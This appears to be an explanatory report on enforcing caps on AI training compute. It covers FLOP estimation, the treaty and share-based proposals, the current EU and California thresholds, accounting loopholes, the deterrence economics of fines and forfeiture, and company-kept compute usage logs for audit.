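# Enforcing limits on AI training with compute-use records and penalties

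## What a training limit restricts and why owned chips are hard to supervise

A training limit is a rule that caps the computing power a firm may use to develop more capable AI models. Researchers have drafted such rules since at least 2023, some to slow AI development and some to halt it until developers can show that stronger models are safe. They target computing power, or compute, because large models need so much of it, it comes from expensive, specialised chips, and a developer can estimate how much a model will need before training starts. The rule is hard to enforce because several of the largest developers run their own data centres, and a regulator who wants to know how the chips there were used last month currently has little choice but to ask the firm.

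### Measuring a training run

In training, chips process a very large amount of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Both run on AI chips, processors designed for the arithmetic involved, and the same chip can usually do either. Nvidia's H100 is the common unit of comparison for these chips.

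The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's operations per second would then be its speed. Sayssa (2025), in *Training compute*, quotes the European Commission's rule of thumb that the total is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. Engineers usually write this as

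C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two, which fits the estimate in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that a training token costs around three times as much as an inference token.

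For a model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they reach half the peak, one GPU-hour (one chip in use for one hour) yields about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, and the run needs roughly 670,000 GPU-hours. A thousand H100s would finish it in four weeks.

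An inspector can therefore estimate the total in two ways, from the model's size and data or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission, calls these the parameter-based and hardware-based methods, and they don't always agree. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the Commission in which a model of one billion parameters takes 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s and uses 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The hours fit that total if the chips ran at about half their peak speed. But under C = 6ND, a model that small would need about 108 trillion tokens of training data to use that much compute, about ten times what Epoch AI gives as typical for modern language models. The gap might come from a larger model that helped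 with the training, from repeated runs, or from chips that sat idle for much of the time, and an inspector who found such a gap in a real filing would want to know which.

### The kinds of limit

The simplest proposal caps the compute used in each training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but under the ban would need prior approval from inspectors. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and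 chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Their ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the four-week run described above would also exceed the limit.

A run of that size would use a tiny share of a large developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI could use chips with the combined computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. That fleet supplies close to 15 billion GPU-hours a year, and the forbidden run would take less than 0.005 percent of them. Records that left one percent of the hours unexplained could hide more than two hundred such runs. This is one reason the MIRI draft would require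 monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. By its figures, 16 H100s working at lower precision pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

Other proposals instead cap the share of the firm's compute that can go to a particular use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, which makes models stronger, 5 percent in safety research, and 45 percent in service to customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, suggests that the US government require firms to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability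 research.

Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it. On that assumption, cutting this compute from 50 to 5 percent of a developer's fleet would slow research to a bit under a third of its former speed. Research would then speed up again as the fleet grew, because the limit is a fixed share of the fleet. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months, so the compute allowed under the 5 percent limit doubles too.

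The minimums would also require a large change in how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading developer, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A 70 percent minimum would nearly reverse that split.

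A firm required to reserve a minimum amount of compute for customers could still use some of it for research. A customer could generate training data with the model and send it back to the firm, and chip-hour counts would not distinguish this from ordinary inference. The AI Futures Project would therefore have firms agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on anything they retain from serving customers. Auditors would need something other than chip-hour counts to check compliance.

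The AI Futures Project also describes a full pause, which it would enforce by setting the customer minimum at 100 percent. Any chip not serving outside customers would have to sit idle. It regards this as a stopgap. It concedes that firms could generate data for later use and that engineers would keep making inference cheaper. IFP, a US think tank, prefers a conditional rule that would shift compute from the risky activities to inference or safety work once automated AI research passes a risk threshold.

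### What present law does with compute

The EU and California already use training compute as a legal trigger for duties, but neither prohibits training above its threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The provider may contest the presumption, but otherwise must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, track serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers above 10^26 FLOP to publish safety plans and report incidents.

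| Training compute (FLOP) | Instrument | Status | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Prior approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Current guidance | Indicates a general-purpose model |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | In force | Presumption of systemic risk, with added duties |
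| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | Reports to the Department of Commerce |
| 10^26 | California's frontier AI act | In force | Safety plans and incident reports |

As of December 2026 no legislature appears to have enacted a cap on training compute. The nearest equivalents in the United States are bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of 18 November, lists the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development in the face of "an imminent catastrophic risk", and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. The survey expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats compute limits as one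 of many proposals. Anyone designing enforcement for a cap therefore has no statute to work from and has to borrow from the threshold laws and other fields.

### Why ownership matters

When a firm rents chips from a cloud company, that company has its own record of how much they were used. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. They pointed out that cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, and that chip-hours can be converted into operations. Billing records are also good evidence because a provider loses revenue if it records too few hours, and a customer will complain if it is charged for too many. The provider can also cut off access during a training run.

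None of this holds for a firm that runs its own chips. It probably keeps scheduling records for its own purposes, but it writes and stores them itself and can change them, and no supplier holds a second copy. Egan and Heim designed their scheme mainly for cloud companies. They suggest that the term "compute provider" might also cover large technology companies that use their compute internally, but they leave that question to further work.

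Switching chips from a permitted use to a forbidden one may leave no outward sign. Gan cites a 2026 filing in which Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between model development, paying customers and internal needs. Such a firm could switch chips from serving customers to training without buying, moving or connecting anything. Satellite images and sales records can help show that a data centre exists, but they provide very little evidence of how its owner divided the chips' time between uses.

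Even rented chips can be hard to supervise, because a meter that counts hours may not show what the hours were used for. Gan cites research finding that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training or inference, but thinks it is much harder to distinguish safety research from capability research.

Share rules also require deciding whose compute to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own clouds and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that capacity belongs to the developer, who may be unable to redirect it to research. Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own and pays for the compute, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Whether the capacity is counted can decide whether a firm is in breach. For example, a developer that controls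 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers fails a rule requiring at least 70 percent for that purpose. If it may add 40 units that partners use to serve its models, its share becomes 100 out of 140, or 71 percent, and it passes with no change in how any chips are used.

### What counts toward the limit

A similar problem arises with a single run, because developers do a good deal of computing before and after the main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. They leave out test runs and the shorter fine-tuning that follows.

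Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting nearly everything, including the creation of training data, the training of any "teacher" model, and discarded runs. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model whose output V3 learned from, a process called distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a narrower count that leaves out discarded branches and repeated computation. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers shift work into the exempt categories.

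Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much developers could gain from such exemptions, starting with fine-tuning. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later add 4 × 10^24 FLOP of further general training. Each step is below a 10^25 threshold, so the model crosses it only if the law adds the two together. They recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because its effect on general performance becomes statistically detectable at about that point. Their examples are older model families such as Flan and Minerva, so the 15 percent line is a weak guide to the longer reinforcement-learning phases that developers now use.

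The other techniques save more. By their estimates, reusing an existing model through distillation and related methods can cut the training compute for a given ability by up to about ten times, and enlarging a smaller trained model instead of training from scratch saves 20 to 76 percent. Spending 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on inference can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. They warn that these numbers come from experiments that weren't designed to measure the savings. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a rapid shift toward inference during deployment could derail governance by training thresholds.

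A loophole in a reporting threshold lets some models go unreported, but the same loophole in a ban lets developers build the models the ban is meant to prevent. If distillation saves a factor of ten in compute, a developer could comply with a 10^24 limit and still produce a model comparable to one from a 10^25 run.

EU practice already leans toward the wide count. The AI Act's cumulative figure includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation (text that one model writes for training another), and the European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines to the subject. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the compute used to train a model also counts toward the total for any distilled or compressed version of it. Outsiders who modify someone else's model generally become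 providers in their own right once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and names fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large trial searches. But generating synthetic data with a finished model changes no parameters, so a literal reading of the definition may exclude it.

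If all compute counted toward the limit, work that makes models safer would use up part of a firm's allowance. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, provided that the developer gives an auditable justification in an itemised report. They would also exempt models and data that others have released openly, unless the same developer released them in, say, the previous six months. The AI Futures Project distrusts the exemption for safety work because it expects most research to mix safety with capability and regulators to know less than the firm. It would instead have auditors ensure that firms publish the research done under a safety allocation. A firm that used this allocation for capability research would then pay for the compute and share the results with its competitors. This looks easier to enforce, though the AI Futures Project admits that firms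 may keep their best methods out of work they have to publish, which would make the safety research less useful.

These choices determine what a regulator can punish. A firm that leaves discarded runs out of its total breaks the rule under Casper and colleagues' count but complies under the Frontier Model Forum's. If the rule doesn't specify whether to include those runs, the firm can argue that it read the rule in good faith, and a court may well agree. Estimates raise the same difficulty. Casper and colleagues accept that developers will sometimes need them, and suggest that regulators publish estimation methods and acceptable margins of error in advance.

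### From record to penalty

Enforcement needs four things in order: a record of what the chips did, a check of that record against evidence the firm does not control, a finding that the firm broke a stated rule, and a penalty. Which step is weakest depends on the rule. Under a full pause, the finding is easy because almost any training job is a violation. A cap on single runs makes the check hard, because the forbidden run is such a small part of total compute use. A cap on shares makes the finding hard, because the firm and the regulator can agree on every hour in the log and still dispute which hours were research. The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so the enforcer does not have to argue about intent. The chances of success at each step multiply, so if the record, the check and the finding each succeed four times in five, a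 violator faces the penalty only about half the time.

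## How large a penalty must be to deter a firm

A penalty deters a firm only if the firm expects breaking the limit to be worse than obeying it, even allowing for the chance of not being caught. Beccaria and Bentham made this comparison in the eighteenth century, and economists took it up again after *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker treats an offence as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect more from it than from the best lawful use of their time and money. Because the theory needs no special account of criminal character, it is easy to apply to a company.

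### The deterrence condition

Call the firm's gain from a violation G, the detection probability p and the penalty F. G counts only what the violation adds to the firm's lawful earnings from the same chips. A firm that breaks the rule and keeps its gain can expect to end up with G − pF, while a firm that obeys gains nothing extra. A firm that weighs only money therefore obeys when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

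pF ≥ G, or F ≥ G/p

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) bases its survey of the field on the same comparison. The comparison assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, so a one-in-four chance of losing 8 billion dollars is as unwelcome to it as a certain loss of 2 billion.

Forfeiture changes the sum, because the firm then keeps G only if nobody catches it. Its expected result from cheating falls to (1 − p)G − pF, and it obeys when

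F ≥ (1 − p)G/p

*ECO/CPO-DAG*, a 2026 proposal for exposing false reports in supply chains, sets out the conditions for deterrence with and without forfeiture of the gain. It recommends the higher penalty, the one for cases without forfeiture, wherever a cheat might keep the gain after discovery.

A hypothetical firm would gain 2 billion dollars from a forbidden training run, and there is a 25 percent chance that the regulator discovers and proves it. To deter the firm, the fine must be at least 8 billion dollars if the firm keeps the gain when caught, or at least 6 billion if it must also forfeit the gain.

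| Detection probability | Fine needed if the firm keeps the gain | Fine needed with full forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| 40% | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 80% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Forfeiture lowers the fine by 2 billion dollars in every row, because losing the model already costs the firm that much. With or without forfeiture, the total loss on discovery must be G/p. Forfeiture accounts for a quarter of that loss at 25 percent detection and four-fifths at 80 percent.

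This matters because a regulator will rarely know G, and good detection combined with forfeiture greatly reduces how far the fine falls short when the regulator underestimates it. Suppose the true gain is 3 billion dollars, but the regulator has set its fine to deter a gain of 2 billion. At 25 percent detection, the fine is too small by 4 billion dollars without forfeiture and by 3 billion with it. At 80 percent detection, the shortfalls are 1.25 billion without forfeiture and 0.25 billion with it.

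The firm acts on its own estimate of p, which may differ from the true figure. Nobody has measured p for training limits, and the nearest measurements concern corporate fraud.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence, because a firm that might be fined anyway gains less by obeying. The fine must therefore be larger. If q is the chance that an innocent firm pays, the condition becomes F ≥ G/(p − q). With q at 5 percent, the fine needed to deter the invented firm rises from 8 billion dollars to 10 billion. Fear of mistaken convictions may also discourage lawful work.

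Much of the economic literature bases the fine on the harm done, divided by the probability of detection (p), rather than on the firm's gain (G). Under that rule, a polluter who saves more than the damage costs others should pollute and pay the fine. The drafters of training limits do not want firms to exceed the limits by paying a fine, and nobody can reliably price the harm from a dangerous model. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a society that gives no weight to the offender's gain would want stronger and possibly complete deterrence. G is therefore the better starting point for a training limit.

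### Fines larger than the firm can pay

By this arithmetic, a regulator could spend less on inspections by raising the fine. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines a very large fine with a near-zero chance of detection, because police and courts use up resources while a fine only transfers money. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a firm used its chips under the Project's compute shares, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. It would still prefer to have auditors inside the companies.

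At 1 percent detection, the hypothetical firm would need a fine of 200 billion dollars, which it may not be able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how wrongdoers behave when they cannot pay in full. Someone with assets of 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 dollars the same as one of 30,000, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility worth 100 million dollars may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only its 100 million.

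If W is the most that a firm can pay, any fine above W deters no more than W does. The regulator then has to reach a minimum detection probability:

p ≥ G/W without forfeiture, and p ≥ G/(G + W) with it

Suppose the invented firm can pay at most 5 billion dollars, not counting the forbidden model and the income from it. To deter the firm, the chance of detection must be at least 40 percent without forfeiture, or about 29 percent with it. At 25 percent, no fine the firm can pay would deter it, because even with forfeiture the fine would have to be 6 billion dollars.

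A firm can also lower W on purpose, for example by giving the forbidden training run to a subsidiary with few assets. When an employee cannot pay a fine, Polinsky and Shavell would put it on the employer. The same reasoning supports fining the parent company.

In Shavell's analysis, the problem is milder under rules that free a careful party from liability than under rules that make it pay for any harm, however careful it was. A training limit is a rule of the first kind, since a firm that stays below it owes nothing. A penalty can therefore deter a firm whose assets are worth less than the damage its model might do, as long as the firm can pay a penalty larger than its gain from exceeding the limit.

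Becker's work gives another reason not to rely on rare, enormous fines. Judges often say that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and in his theory this holds for people who like taking risks. If the founders of AI companies like taking risks, halving the probability of a fine and doubling its size would weaken deterrence even though the expected penalty stayed the same.

### Small breaches and large ones

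A firm that decides to break a limit also decides by how much. Economists call the effect of penalties on that second choice marginal deterrence, a term that Polinsky and Shavell trace to Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay from 1970. If both breaches carry the same detection probability, the fine for the larger one must exceed the fine for the smaller one by at least the extra gain divided by p:

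F₂ − F₁ ≥ (G₂ − G₁)/p

Suppose the hypothetical firm would gain $0.5 billion from a small breach and $2 billion from a large one. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the fines must be at least $2 billion and $8 billion to deter it. A flat fine of $8 billion would also deter both breaches if the regulator has estimated the gains correctly. But suppose the true gains are $2.5 billion and $4 billion. The flat fine has an expected cost of $2 billion, so the firm would choose the large breach, which nets it $2 billion, over the small one, which nets $0.5 billion. If the fine for the large breach were $16 billion and the fine for the small one stayed at $8 billion, the firm would only break even on the large breach and would choose the small one instead.

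Training makes this problem worse because the violation grows every hour the run continues. Once a run has passed the limit, deliberately or by mistake, a flat fine gives the firm no reason to stop. Polinsky and Shavell describe a polluter whose expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon of waste to $500 for five. A fine for training could likewise rise with each FLOP above the limit.

A firm can't pay more than its assets, so a scale of fines that rises steeply with the size of the violation may require very low fines at the bottom. Polinsky and Shavell find that some leniency toward small violations is worthwhile because, although it leads to more of them, it also moves some offenders away from large ones. The regulator can also make larger violations more likely to be detected by spending more effort on the largest possible runs. Those runs should already be easier to find because the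 firm has more GPU-hours to explain.

### Firms that report themselves

A firm may learn of its own violation before the regulator does, for instance because an engineer misjudged the size of a run or a team hid one from management. Polinsky and Shavell, drawing on a 1994 paper by Kaplow and Shavell, show that a lower fine for self-reported violations can get such firms to report themselves with almost no loss of deterrence. If the fine is 1,000 dollars and the detection probability is 10 percent, a violator who stays silent pays 100 dollars on average, so it will confess if the fine for doing so is 99 dollars. The fine for a self-reported violation therefore has to be slightly below pF, the detection probability times the fine for an unreported violation.

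The reporting fine must also be at least G, or the firm could violate the limit, confess and still make a profit. In the invented case, with a fine of 8 billion dollars, the expected penalty and G are both 2 billion, which leaves no room for a discount. Raising the fine to 8.4 billion raises the expected penalty to 2.1 billion, and a reporting fine of 2.05 billion then works.

Forfeiture leaves even less room for a fine on firms that report themselves, because a firm that surrenders the model has already lost the 2 billion dollars. If the fine for being caught is 6.4 billion, a firm that stays silent is on average 0.1 billion worse off than if it had obeyed, so it will report itself only if the fine for doing so is below 0.1 billion.

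The discount must also end once an investigation begins. Otherwise the firm could stay silent, confess when inspectors arrived and pay 2.05 billion dollars one time in four. Its expected cost would be about 0.5 billion dollars, for a gain of 2 billion.

Self-reporting saves the regulator from having to find and prove the violation, and it can limit the damage. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a toxic leak, which is easier to contain when the authorities hear of it early. A forbidden model is likewise easier to contain before the firm has deployed it or used it to train others. But Polinsky and Shavell also cite work by Arlen showing that a company may avoid monitoring its employees if what it discovers makes it liable. An AI developer that feared this liability would have a reason to keep vague usage logs, so the discount for self-reporting should cover violations that its own records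 reveal.

### Late penalties and managers who decide

Years can pass between a violation and the payment of a fine, and a firm cares less about money it will lose later. With a yearly discount rate r and a delay of T years, the condition without forfeiture becomes

F ≥ G(1 + r)^T/p

At a discount rate of 15 percent and a delay of four years, the fine needed to deter the hypothetical firm rises from 8 billion dollars to about 14 billion. Delay also weakens forfeiture, because after four years the model may be obsolete, and the firm may have spent the income or used the model to train successors. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes the same effect in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. Because of discounting, late detection deters cheating less, so deterrence takes more monitoring.

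The managers who decide on the run have their own gains and losses. Suppose a manager expects to make 40 million dollars from her shares if the run succeeds. With a 25 percent chance of detection, only a personal loss of at least 160 million dollars would deter her. Her employer can cut her pay or dismiss her, but if she owns 30 million dollars, no financial penalty would be large enough. A manager who sells her shares and leaves before the violation is found may lose nothing.

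Polinsky and Shavell argue that threatening employees with prison can be worthwhile even when the firm can pay the whole fine. Their example is bid-rigging, which a company may be unable to prevent through its contracts with staff. Imprisonment costs the public money and harms the prisoner, but if the threat works and courts make few mistakes, hardly anyone goes to prison.

### What a violation is worth in an AI race

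For a developer racing its competitors, G may be the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. The cost of the computing is a poor guide to G. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million GPU-hours on H100s at half their peak speed, which costs roughly 110 million dollars at an assumed 2 dollars an hour. A fine of three times that would be 330 million dollars, about 4 percent of the 8 billion needed to deter the invented firm.

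The revenue that compute would earn from customers is probably a lower bound on what it is worth to a firm that uses it for research. In his earlier study of how developers divide their compute, Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, which reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's capacity and calls the company "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn from customers. He draws this inference from a legal filing and does not measure the value directly.

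One could also estimate the gain from a violation by counting the months of lead it produces. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a firm that is allowed to use 5 percent of its compute for capability research and secretly uses 10 percent works about 41 percent faster. In a year it does about seventeen months of work at the permitted pace. If each of the five extra months brings 400 million dollars in profit, the violation is worth 2 billion dollars, the same as the invented firm's gain.

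The value of those months depends on whether the lead grows or shrinks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so an early lead could grow. But rivals also learn from the leader. In Gan's calibration, which uses assumed rather than measured inputs, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress that way. A firm may give away some of its lead by selling access to its forbidden model. Hiding the model protects the lead, but the firm then cannot earn money directly from the model.

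G can be much larger if it includes the increase in the firm's valuation. If investors value the invented firm at 200 billion dollars, a lead that raises that value by 1 percent is worth 2 billion, and a lead that raises it by 10 percent is worth 20 billion. At 25 percent detection, the second case would require a fine of 80 billion. Some of the increase would probably disappear when investors learned of the violation, much as it would under forfeiture, but shareholders who had already sold would keep their profit.

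G also depends on what a firm expects its rivals to do. A firm that believes its rivals are cheating may expect to lose its market if it obeys. In Gan's model, both sides can still end up cheating in a race even when monitoring is good enough to support cooperation. Visible enforcement against one firm could therefore lower the gain other firms expect from cheating.

### When a firm expects a decisive lead

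Some developers may expect a decisive lead, an advantage so large that no rival can recover from it. In theory, a fine can still deter them. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models one AI company copying another by training on its output, and proves that a large enough penalty always stops the copying if detection is reliable. But a violator can't pay more than it owns, so without forfeiture, no fine deters a firm whose gain exceeds its assets, even if detection is certain.

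Suppose the hypothetical firm now expects to gain 100 billion dollars and can still pay only 5 billion. If it forfeited the entire gain when caught, the chance of detection would have to reach 95 percent to deter it. The firm could expect to gain that much without being confident of winning, because a one-in-ten chance of a trillion dollars has an expected value of 100 billion. If its managers believe that a rival will ruin them unless they cheat, a fine would take only what they expect to lose anyway.

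Timing also matters, because a court may be unable to take back a lead that has become decisive. In Gan's illustrative numbers for two countries, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each side, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time to respond. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. If the two countries start level and passing the rival is enough to be decisive, there is no time to respond, so no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating.

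The payoffs are invented and the players are states, which have no court above them. But deterring a violation would still differ from preventing it if the player were a company. A regulator that accepts a 32 percent chance of detection is relying on the firm to make the same calculation the regulator does.

If fines can't deter such a firm, forfeiture or prevention would seem to have to do the work. Forfeiture helps only as far as it recovers the gain. A regulator can order the deletion of a model, but engineers will remember what they learned from it, and copies or successors may survive. If it recovers a share k of the gain, the condition becomes

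F ≥ G/p − kG

For the original firm, with 2 billion dollars at stake and 25 percent detection, recovering half the gain instead of all of it raises the fine needed to deter it from 6 billion to 7 billion, a manageable increase. The firm that expects to gain 100 billion and can pay 5 billion would lose at most 55 billion if the regulator recovered half the gain, so even certain detection would not deter it. Forfeiture works against such a firm only if the regulator almost always finds the violation, finds it early and recovers nearly everything.

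A regulator that can do all this could also stop the run before it finishes, which would leave the firm with much less to keep. If findings arrive at random, as in Gan's model, the regulator would have to discover runs an average of about ten days after they start to catch 95 percent of month-long runs before they end. For three-month runs, the average could be a month. Prevention may also become harder over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a proposal for states to deter one another by threatening to disable rival AI projects. It warns that better algorithms and hardware may eventually let developers advance AI without big data centres, which would leave inspectors with fewer obvious places to look.

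The case against fines may be too strong, however, because a lead that looks decisive may not be. In one of Gan's scenarios, the weaker country cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the stronger one waits. The weaker country's models overtake the stronger country's frozen ones, but the stronger country restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. The threat of prison also does not depend on the firm's assets, and it stops deterring managers only if they expect success to put them beyond the law's reach.

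A regulator cannot tell which firms believe a decisive lead is within reach. It can set fines to deter the firms that don't, but it would need inspections fast enough to stop those that do.

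## Usage logs kept by the company

Fines and inspections both require a record of what a firm's chips did, and only the firm can currently produce that record for chips it owns. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the most detailed plan for such records. Each developer would log all its chip time, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The paper calls the resulting report a verified compute allocation disclosure. No developer appears to have published a trial of the scheme.

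### What each entry records

Each log entry records a job's GPU-hours, chip type and time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User | Content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference (customers) | API key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
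| Internal inference (staff and their agents) | API key | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training; R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript | The work it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies the account behind a request. Some users have zero-retention terms, under which the developer does not keep their requests or the model's replies. For these users, the log would hold a token count but no transcript.

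Links between log entries would let an auditor follow work that AI agents start on their own. If an engineer asks an agent to improve a training method, the conversation counts as internal inference and the experiments the agent launches count as R&D. The entries for the conversation and the experiments would link to each other.

In Dean and Larsen's sample log, one research job uses 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and its entry includes an engineer's name, a training script and a dataset. The entry for a classifier that looks for misuse lists 41 million tokens, the same number as in one customer's entry. An auditor could look for matches like this, since a firm that invented a customer would also have to invent the log entry for monitoring that customer.

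The R&D entries have no field for an experiment's purpose, so an auditor has to work it out from the code and data, which takes skill and time.

### From chip time to published shares

The firm then converts its GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, which matters for developers that use several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and its filing does not include the number of each.

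Whether a firm is in breach can depend on the conversion ratio. Suppose a firm owns 50,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips, and rates each newer chip at 2.5 H100s, so its fleet counts as 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it uses 6,000 of the newer chips for capability research, it declares a share of 15 percent. But if each newer chip is actually equivalent to three H100s, the fleet counts as 110,000 H100-equivalents and the research chips as 18,000, or 16.4 percent. The firm would then be over a 15 percent cap that its declared share met.

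There may be no single correct ratio. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can deliver very different amounts of useful computing in two configurations. Dean and Larsen want firms to publish their ratios, so outsiders can at least see which one a firm chose and whether it changed.

Next, the firm uses a mixture of AI and human classifiers to sort its work into capabilities and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute broadly, as any compute that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training stronger models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that they cannot define the category precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a firm can't get large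 capability gains from work that isn't counted as capabilities.

Finally, the firm estimates its idle compute: spare chips kept to replace failed ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. The result might look like the first column below. The second column comes from the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), and shows the same firm after it has moved most of its research compute to other uses.

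| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% (implied by the totals) |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen define the customer inference that feeds into training as part of external inference, but the shares add up to 100 percent only if it is counted in addition to the 19 percent for serving customers. They count it toward capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent before reallocation and 20 percent after. The chart has no separate line for internal inference, which their definitions divide between capabilities and safety.

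The AI Futures Project's minimums for customers and safety research leave only 5 percent for anything else, so a firm with 7 percent of its chips idle would be in breach even if it did no capability research. Such a rule has to specify whether idle chips count toward that 5 percent. Auditors would also need to confirm that chips reported as idle really were.

### The disclosure and the auditor

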